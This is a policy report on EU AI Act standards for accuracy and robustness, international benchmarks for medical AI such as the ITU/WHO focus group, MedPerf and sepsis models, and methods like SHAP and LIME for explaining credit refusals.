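EN 18286, on quality management, has completed the whole process. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. The statuses of the drafts below come from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal.

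| Standard | Subject | Main article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging | 12 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness: transparency | 13 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness: human oversight | 14 | Draft in July 2026 |
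| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft in July 2026 |

A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its products. EN 18286 makes providers more likely to test carefully, but it does not provide the tests themselves. A lender could write a test plan, carry it out, file the results and correct its mistakes, as a good quality system requires, and still have a model that ranks applicants badly in a recession.

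The table has no general standard for accuracy and robustness. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues expected the trustworthiness framework to cover robustness, but none of its three parts on the July list mentions robustness in the title. The list includes only major projects, and JTC 21 had 35 standards in development, so the work may be going on under another title. The Commission's request still includes robustness.

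The whole programme is late. The Commission's original deadline was 30 April 2025, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were still adopting what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the members would skip the formal vote.

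When the members skip the vote, JTC 21 leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version. For example, if a hospital association pointed out that a robustness clause ignored changes of scanner, the first version would still appear without the correction. If the Commission cited that version, providers could rely on the flawed clause until a revision replaced it.

The July 2026 Omnibus extended the original Act's deadlines by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products. The new dates also appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. According to the Omnibus's preamble, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. CEN and CENELEC chose to skip votes when they had less time, so the case for doing so is now weaker.

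But the extra time is limited. EN 18286 took 94 days to take legal effect after adoption. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt a robustness standard by the end of August 2027 for it to have legal effect by 2 December. A lender would then have no time between the standard's citation and the deadline to run the tests and fix any problems they revealed.

### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

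Article 15(2) separately requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with benchmarking authorities and metrology authorities, which keep a country's measurements consistent. *Recital 74*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the Commission should collaborate with international partners. This is the Act's clearest opening for a benchmark shared with countries outside the EU, but it has no deadline, and the Commission could fulfil the duty even if nobody develops one.

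Some of the Commission's research is relevant to the task. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a literature review in which the Commission's in-house scientists identified nine challenges for AI benchmarks and policies that might reduce them. MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports on six studies by the Centre that propose methods and benchmarks for general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter. These studies may help the Commission supervise the makers of chatbots, but a hospital could not use them to compare two AI systems that read X-rays.

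The Commission's request for standards on accuracy and robustness probably matters more in practice, because it could lead to methods with legal effect. But a standard wouldn't provide the images, loan records or grid simulations needed to apply those methods. The Commission could use Article 15(2) to encourage someone to build them, and metrology institutes would be natural partners because they already run comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object.

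### Are the robustness terms too vague to test?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act does not say which aspect of performance must remain stable or which changes a system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, while one that reads text may have to cope with typing errors or unusual synonyms.

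Tamponi and colleagues also doubt that general standards can close the gap. They consider it hardly feasible to write a small number of standards for all sectors that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, as the Joint Research Centre wanted. The Commission's formal request partly supports them. It allows for domain-specific specifications and expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to choose among them.

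The argument is only partly convincing as a criticism of Article 15 itself, because EU product laws are deliberately vague and a list of disturbances in the Act would soon have been out of date. It works better against the standards, which are meant to be specific, but even there the evidence is limited. The main example is the pair of medical imaging studies, on tuberculosis and kidney cancer, which tested robustness in incompatible ways. The researchers were free to choose any test they liked. A general standard could require every medical image classifier to be tested against both deliberate attacks and a change of population, which would remove much of the difference.

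It could not as easily specify how strong the attacks should be or which populations to use. The domain standards that Tamponi and colleagues propose would do that, each with a catalogue of likely disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them. Their proposed repository of practices would link each test method to the risks it addresses and its known limitations, and show which benchmarks suit which kinds of system. It would also cover regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision.

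The maker of a tuberculosis detector, for example, could look up chest X-rays and find that a change of scanner is a known risk, with a recommended test and a suitable benchmark for it. If the company had developed a better test for portable scanners, it could submit the test for others to use until the official standard was updated.

The repository's weak point is that its entries would be for information only, so a company that used a newer and harder test would gain no presumption of conformity from it. The company might also find a defect that the official test would have missed, and have to fix it before selling the product. Companies would have more reason to submit tests that their own products already pass. The repository would need editors who could reject such tests, but CEN and CENELEC, which would run it, are already struggling to finish the standards.

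The Omnibus takes a small step towards sector-specific standards. Its preamble calls on the Commission to request, without undue delay, documents for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law in Annex I. That would help makers of medical devices. Credit scoring and energy supply are in Annex III, so they would not benefit in the same way. The new documents are supposed to build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so any sector rules on robustness would probably have to wait for a general robustness standard.

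### Who writes the tests

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts in JTC 21 work for, which clients the consultants among them represent, and what the committee discusses at its meetings.

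Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, argue that the EU has strong reasons to delegate technical rules to private bodies, but also needs to keep control of them because they are so political. The Commission's account of its role has shifted. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they work. In its 12 February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it called that quotation incomplete and accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but do not draft the standards.

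The evidence on industry's influence is poor. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. But it said it had no official statistics, and the committee's membership list does not show who employs each person. The independent experts might include consultants with corporate clients, the kind of connection the complaint wanted disclosed. Even an accurate headcount would not show who wrote the drafts. A company can pay an engineer to spend half of every week on a standard, which few patient groups could afford.

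The Commission also defended industry's role. Companies that build AI have much of the technical knowledge needed to draft a test, and they will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not explain why the public should not know who the participants are. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent. Their rules also keep working documents within the organisations involved.

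EU judges have ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once it has cited a standard, and that publishing minutes and earlier papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on such papers. Outsiders can see a draft at the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices. Under the 2025 shortcut, outsiders' comments may also have to wait for the next version.

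The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office published the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

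The Commission did not break the rules of good administration, but the campaigners were right that outsiders can see too little. The Ombudsman judged the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not settle whether companies have weakened any particular test. To find out, someone would have to compare successive drafts and see who proposed each change, but the papers needed for this remain confidential.

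Companies can also shape tests without influencing the committee. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers increasingly set the standards by which their own systems are measured. If a robustness standard lets the provider choose the disturbances, the metric and the threshold, every provider writes its own test, even if only patient groups and academics sat on the committee. Publishing the minutes would show who argued for such a clause, but only a more specific standard would take the choice away from the provider.

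## Health: the ITU and WHO attempt at a common benchmark

In July 2018, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecommunications, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up the Focus Group on AI for Health. The two United Nations agencies wanted a standard way to assess AI that diagnoses patients, decides who needs care first or recommends treatment. They began this work nearly five years before the European Commission first requested standards for AI. The group closed on 30 September 2023, according to ITU's *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*. It produced 36 documents and a prototype testing platform, but apparently no benchmark that companies could routinely enter and regulators could rely on.

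The group's testing guide, *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (ITU, 2023), explains that developers' own tests are not enough, partly because outsiders cannot see how a company chose its test cases. Academic research has a similar problem. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, found that 74% of recent papers on AI in healthcare relied on private data or did not share their code.

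### How the test was supposed to work

The focus group set up 24 topic groups, on subjects such as malaria, snakebite and radiology, and each had to define its own task, data and metrics. Separate working groups advised them on shared matters such as ethics and regulation. So the members expected to need about two dozen benchmarks for health alone, all following a common procedure.

For example, to test software that looks for malaria parasites in microscope images of blood, the topic group first states what the software is for and which patients it will serve. It then collects test images from several countries, because a model that works with one hospital's equipment often does worse with another's. More images may not help if they all come from the same kind of patient, so ITU recommends a sampling plan that sets how many cases the test needs from each group, such as boys aged 10 to 15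 or women in their seventies who smoke. Because nobody can list every relevant difference in advance, hospitals that use the software should report unexpected failures so that the organisers can account for them in the next test set.

Experts then have to agree on the correct answer for each image. Suppose two of three specialists see parasites on a slide and the third does not. A majority vote would label the patient as infected, but a genetic test of the blood might prove the third specialist right. The benchmark would then penalise any model that got the case right. ITU acknowledged that medical experts belong to conflicting schools of thought, and that nobody had yet decided who would choose the experts.

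The organisers keep the test images and answers secret. Developers upload their finished models to a platform that has no internet connection and is run by a trusted third party. The platform runs each model on the images, compares its outputs with the experts' answers and returns only the results.

Even those results can help a developer cheat. Suppose a test has 400 cases, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all really 90% accurate. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score nearly 93% on average, and the developer could advertise that figure although the model is no better than the other 19. ITU therefore wanted organisers to be able to limit how often a developer can submit.

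Organisers also need to break the scores down by patient group, since a good average can hide poor results for groups such as children. This is difficult when a group is small. An early trial of the focus group's audit method examined software that detects eye damage from diabetes. The test data included only six people who had had diabetes for 30 years or more, so one extra error would lower accuracy for that group by about 17 percentage points.

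The plan also covered explainability. Some methods produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a model, and a platform can automatically compare this with the area that experts marked. A close match suggests that the model used the right part of the image, but not that a doctor would understand the explanation. ITU suggested also studying how satisfied users are with the explanations. Satisfaction is a weak measure, though, because a doctor may like an explanation that is wrong.

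Models that did well would go on to clinical trials. A platform can repeat its test cheaply and without risk to patients whenever a developer updates a model. But it cannot show whether nurses will start to ignore the software after too many false alarms.

### Moving the data or moving the model

Hospitals are reluctant to hand over patient records, and companies are reluctant to hand over their models. ITU described three ways to bring the two together:

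| Design | What travels | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed platform | Data and models go to a trusted third party | Organisers can reuse the secret data | Hospitals and companies both have to give something up |
| Remote interface | Test cases go to the company's computers | Companies keep their models | Companies can also keep the test cases |
| Federated testing | Models go to each hospital | Patient data stay where they are | Organisers must protect the models and check that every site runs the same test |

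The remote interface is the least suitable design for a lasting benchmark because every round needs new test cases. Competing models also have to be tested at the same time, or a company could enter one model, save the test cases and use them to train a second. The topic group on symptom checkers still chose this design, which would have let companies keep their trade secrets.

### A prototype but no lasting benchmark

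More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals helped build the focus group's open-source platform. Its evaluation tools covered robustness, bias, uncertainty and the interpretation of a model's outputs, and its questionnaires covered ethics and governance. As designed, the platform came close to being a shared benchmark for robustness, auditability and explainability.

Progress was slow. By the eleventh meeting of the group, known as FG-AI4H, a demonstration version could accept a model for diabetic eye disease, but the group still listed the scoring script and a first full benchmarking cycle as next steps. Nine topic groups later took part in trial audits, where they learned to check a model against technical, clinical and regulatory requirements. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's final report, credits the audits with helping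 them describe their data in a clearer, more standard way. Such descriptions make a model easier to audit, but they don't help a hospital choose between two products.

The focus group does not seem to have produced a working benchmark, if one requires a secret international test set, a custodian and regular rounds that outside companies can enter. ITU calls the platform a proof of concept and the work as a whole "far from complete".

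One reason was money. ITU acknowledges that the group depended on volunteers and two grants from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation. The grants helped to pay for meetings and the platform, but a benchmark also needs people every year to collect, label and guard images, and to replace any that leak.

Companies also had little reason to take part. ITU published its testing guide for information only, with no mandatory provisions, so a company could sell its product without entering the test. A good score might have helped sales, but entering meant risking a bad one, which could have ruined them. Meanwhile, the technology kept changing, and the group did not address large language models, which became popular shortly before it closed.

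Voluntary benchmarks can succeed when the test data are easier to get. *Benchmarking* (Allueva y Álava, 2026), an article for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, describes CASP, a test that protein scientists hold every two years. Researchers predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have only just worked out by experiment. Other research therefore supplies each round with new questions and reliable answers, both of which the malaria group would have had to pay for.

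### The successor's turn to guidance

In July 2023 ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health to continue the work. It inherited the benchmarking documents but has broader aims, which ITU says include sharing knowledge between countries, pooling funds and helping governments introduce AI programmes.

The initiative has moved away from testing products itself. At its second meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, its evaluation group concluded that it was not in a position to certify or evaluate particular tools. According to ITU (2025), the group planned to write toolkits that help governments assess safety, effectiveness and cost. This is a sensible use of a small budget, since a health ministry may need advice on costs and staffing more than a score. But if each ministry adapts the toolkit to its own needs, the results will be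 hard to compare.

Some members still wanted a benchmark. The malaria group hoped to standardise testing on Codabench, a public platform for AI competitions. It reported an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 for its own smartphone-based system, but without a common test nobody could compare that system with its rivals. The data group planned to try federated testing in real health systems. It ranked this as the most demanding of its four goals, and still relied on volunteers and contributions in kind.

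The initiative mostly produced guidance in 2026. Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* reports that the three agencies presented guidelines on intellectual property, data governance and regulation in July. They also asked for case studies ahead of a third meeting, scheduled for September in Hangzhou, China, according to WHO's *Global call for AI for health case studies*. By December 2026 the initiative did not appear to have launched a common benchmark.

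### MedPerf and federated testing

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, has got further with a platform called MedPerf. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. A committee, which might include doctors, regulators and patient groups, defines the task and the metrics. It also supplies code that puts every hospital's data into the same format. Developers package their models to run on any hospital's computers. Each hospital downloads the models, runs them on its own patients' data and decides whether to release the scores. The central server stores neither patient data nor models, but it records who ran which steps and with what results, which helps with later audits of the test.

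In a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans, MedPerf tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) found that the models generally worked well at new hospitals, but that their worst results revealed failures linked to particular data. A test set from two or three hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

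Federated testing makes organisers depend on each hospital to label its own cases and report its scores. Two hospitals may draw the edge of the same tumour differently even if they follow the same instructions. Hospitals can also withhold their scores, so the published average will be too high if hospitals where a model does badly are more likely to withhold them. ITU also warned that a hospital with access to a model could copy it, or subtly alter the test images to make a competitor's model fail.

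The first version of MedPerf was designed mainly to protect hospitals' data, and left developers to do most of the work of protecting their models. In 2026 IT Brief New Zealand reported on tests with Google Cloud that aimed to protect both. If the tests succeed, companies will have one less reason to refuse to let their models be tested.

### What the Epic sepsis model taught

A benchmark that protects privacy well can still mislead if its organisers choose the wrong definition of a correct answer. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, designed it to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

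The researchers looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites the last two figures as a reason to test the model in other hospitals.

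Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. So Epic and the researchers could both have calculated their scores correctly. A shared benchmark would have required them to agree on a definition first.

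Michigan's poor result was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Each system ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results, so this was effectively federated testing. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. It was better at every site, and its results were broadly in line with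 the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

But the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at 14 on a 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. A patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

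The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, because the model needs a blood count and the result was not yet available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would have lowered the share of sepsis cases the model caught from 60% to 42%. A benchmark needs a rule for such cases, because hospitals still have to treat these patients.

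Results also depend on the method of counting. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so testers can judge either the highest score during each patient's stay or every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. A supplier that could choose the method would prefer the per-patient figure, but the per-prediction figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert.

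### Benchmarks for medical language models

Language models make it harder to define a correct answer, because a patient's question can have many good answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote the marking criteria, such as whether an answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria and adds up the points.

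HealthBench mainly measures the quality of answers. It includes a limited test of robustness, in which a model answers the same question several times and testers look at the worst answer. This can reveal a model that is usually right but occasionally dangerous, although it does not show how the model responds when a patient words the question differently. HealthBench does not measure auditability, and it measures explainability only through criteria that reward clear communication.

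MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks that Stanford University researchers presented in 2025, covers a wider range of work, including clinical notes and administrative tasks. It too mostly measures the quality of the output.

A model's score may also be a poor measure of how much it helps people. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 language-model benchmarks, and his colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the percentages are out of date. But a benchmark that tests only the model would miss this kind of failure however good the model was.

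Local conditions matter too. The Agency Fund, which finances development projects, describes an initiative in which health organisations in countries such as Kenya and India will release their benchmarks and results under open licences. This should help others to build tests around real patients and clinics. However, developers can train their models on the questions in open benchmarks, including HealthBench.

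Test questions would be difficult to keep secret. Most commercial language models run on their makers' computers, so testers have to use the remote interface that ITU considered the hardest to secure. Once a tester sends a question, the company could keep it. A medical benchmark for these models would need either a steady supply of new questions, or a contract that forbids companies from storing the questions and a way to check that they comply.

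### Who could adopt a common test

Medical device regulators could give companies a reason to take part, which the focus group could not do. Some regulators already know the group's work, because staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and of regulators in Germany, Brazil and Singapore contributed to one of its papers (ITU, 2022).

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national authorities coordinate their rules, would be a natural place to agree on a test. ITU's list of the focus group's publications includes a document that applies the forum's essential principles for medical devices to AI software. In January 2025 the forum published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data and testing should take place in clinically relevant conditions, but the principles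 don't specify a common data set or a pass mark. The forum cannot bind its members, so each regulator would still have to adopt a benchmark separately.

The FDA assesses each device for its intended use, mostly on evidence that the maker supplies. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline when patients or clinical practice change. It also authorises certain updates in advance if makers explain how they will test them. A shared benchmark would suit this system, because an independent laboratory could run the same secret test after every update. ITU's guide recommends automatic retesting for the same purpose. In the EU, the outside bodies that assess most AI medical devices under device law could also use the results.

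Countries with small regulators could benefit most, since few can afford to test every product themselves. HealthAI (2025), a non-profit organisation that helps governments regulate AI in health, is building a global network of regulators and has brought 28 governments into its community of practice. Its members could share the cost of a test and use each other's results, provided the test data included patients like their own.

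## Finance: explaining credit decisions

Lenders in the US and the EU have to explain why they refuse credit, so they need tools that extract reasons from their models, and regulators need some way to judge those tools. Nobody can supply the right reasons for a lending decision in the way that a specialist or a laboratory can supply the right answer for a health benchmark. A bank can wait to see whether a borrower repays, but no later event will show why its model refused someone.

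### What lenders owe a refused applicant

A US lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. In 1976, Congress added a duty to give reasons, partly so that people could correct mistakes in their records. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that her score was too low.

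The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official commentary. *Comment for 1002.9* states that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. If the lender relied on a credit score from another company, passing on the main factors behind that score does not meet the requirement.

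These duties have survived recent deregulation. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on how the duties apply to complex algorithms and AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A rewrite of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the rewrite's three major changes concern other matters, such as liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still give the actual reasons, though it now has less official advice on how to find them.

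EU law comes closer to requiring an explanation of how a credit decision was made. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling that followed. Under EU data protection law, the customer must be able to understand which of his data the company used and how. Giving him the algorithm would not achieve this, but it could be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see.

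The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) adds a right for consumer credit applicants to ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review when a lender assesses them by automated means. Lenders must also document their procedures and the information they used, which should help auditors. Πιτσιλλούδης's *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις* (2026), written for the Cyprus News Agency, reports that the rules took effect on 20 November 2026. But a directive needs national legislation, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that in October the Commission gave Spain, which was late, two months to catch up. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk, begin only in December 2027.

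A tool could be good at picking factors for an American refusal letter but poor at showing an Austrian customer what would have changed the result, so a shared benchmark would have to test the two tasks separately.

### How SHAP and LIME find reasons

Most tools for explaining credit decisions use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a model's output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It builds on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the joint winnings of a game among its players.

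SHAP starts from a reference, such as a typical applicant. It switches the reference's inputs to those of the real applicant one at a time and records how far the output moves at each step. Since the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. For a model *f* with two inputs, *a* and *b*, the contribution of *a* is

φ(*a*) = ½[*f*(*a*, *b*₀) − *f*(*a*₀, *b*₀)] + ½[*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*₀, *b*)]

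where *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the reference values. The first bracket covers the order in which *a* changes first, and the second covers the order in which *b* has already changed.

Suppose a model adds 4 risk points only if a borrower has both missed a payment and used up her card limit. Whichever input changes first adds nothing and the second adds 4, so SHAP averages over the two orders and assigns 2 points to each input. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so tools sample them or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

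LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and runs the model on them all. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights show which inputs matter most for similar applicants. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can produce different reasons for the same refusal. A lender can reuse the same random numbers to get the same answer every time, but that answer will still depend on which numbers it picked.

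### One applicant with two main reasons

Even without randomness, the main reason for a refusal can depend on a choice that has nothing to do with the applicant. Imagine a lender that calculates risk as

score = 2*a* + 3*b*

where *a* is the number of payments someone missed last year and *b* is the share of her credit card limit that she has used. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 3.8. An applicant who missed one payment and has used her whole limit scores 2 + 3 = 5.

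For a weighted sum like this, SHAP's formula reduces to the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The lender could compare her with people it only just approved or with everyone who applied:

| Reference group | Average *a* and *b* | Average score | Due to missed payments | Due to card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only just approved | 0.5 and 0.9 | 3.7 | 2 × 0.5 = **1.0** | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
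| All applicants | 0.9 and 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 3 × 0.8 = **2.4** |

A rejected applicant's main problem may be a missed payment when she is compared with people who barely qualified for a loan, but her card debt when she is compared with all applicants. Both calculations are correct. Under US law, the CFPB's commentary lets lenders select the reasons they give using either comparison group, or any method that produces substantially similar results to either.

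If the model used only two factors, the lender could list both in its letter. With 300 inputs, however, the choice of reference could determine which four the letter lists, so two honest lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different letters.

The kind of explanation that the EU court suggested avoids this problem. To get her score down to 3.8, she would have needed either no missed payment or card use of no more than 60%. This is true whichever group she belongs to or is compared with. The lender still has to choose which change to mention: she cannot undo a missed payment, but she can pay off part of her card balance.

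Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. This is good advice for lending if a readable model predicts repayment about as well, because it removes the risk that an explanation tool misdescribes the model. But the score in this example is fully readable, and the main reason for a result still changes with the reference used for comparison.

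### Measures of a good explanation

ISO/IEC TS 6254 does not specify how good an explanation must be, but researchers have proposed many measures of explanation quality, most of which assess faithfulness, stability or agreement between methods.

To measure faithfulness, testers replace the values of the factors that an explanation names and see how much the model's output changes. If it changes more than when they replace randomly chosen factors, the explanation has identified something the model uses. But the result depends on the replacement values, known as the reference. In the lender's example, resetting card use to the average for all applicants lowers the score by 2.4, while resetting missed payments lowers it by only 0.2. When the averages come from applicants who were only just approved, the drops are 0.3 and 1.0. Each explanation passes only the test that uses its own reference,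 so a benchmark would need to fix the reference in advance.

Replacing values can also create applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a low income and a rich person's tax bill. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its output for such an applicant may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when testers generate it again or do so for a very similar applicant. An unstable explanation is hard to defend to a regulator. But stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since a tool that always gave "income" as the reason would score perfectly.

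Agreement can be as simple as the share of top factors that two methods have in common. A stricter measure, Kendall's τ, compares the order in which they rank the factors:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five factors form ten pairs. One reversed pair gives a τ of 0.8 and two give 0.6.

Two explanation methods can also agree because they share a weakness, as Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial applicants, who often don't resemble real ones. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises the artificial applicants and scores them by harmless criteria while discriminating against real people. Both tools may then report harmless reasons for the model's decisions.

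### How well the tools work

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford University published a test of commercial explanation tools in 2022, in which seven technology companies took part. The researchers used US credit records to build lending models of different complexity, including simple weighted sums and neural networks, and tested whether the tools could find the factors behind a refusal. They assessed the tools' answers for faithfulness, consistency between tools, and usefulness in helping a lender comply with the law.

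Some tools reliably found factors that mattered, even in complex models, but others did not. No tool was best at every task, and different tools named different factors for the same decision. So a lender can't assume that its refusal letters are accurate just because it has bought an explanation tool. The study's design would be a good starting point for a benchmark because every company had to explain the same models.

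In the same year, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84% had run into this in their daily work. They then applied six methods, including SHAP and LIME, to models built on four data sets, one of which contained German loan records, and found that the methods often disagreed. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

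Later work suggests that better software will not eliminate these disagreements. In 2022, Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed that popular explanation methods can all be understood as simple approximations of a model, each accurate over a different range of inputs. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, as with the two reference groups in the lender's example.

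Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for sufficiently complex models, SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change in an input. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP usually fails on credit models. But a lender that wants to tell an applicant what would have changed its decision should test changes to the inputs on the model itself instead of inferring their effects from SHAP.

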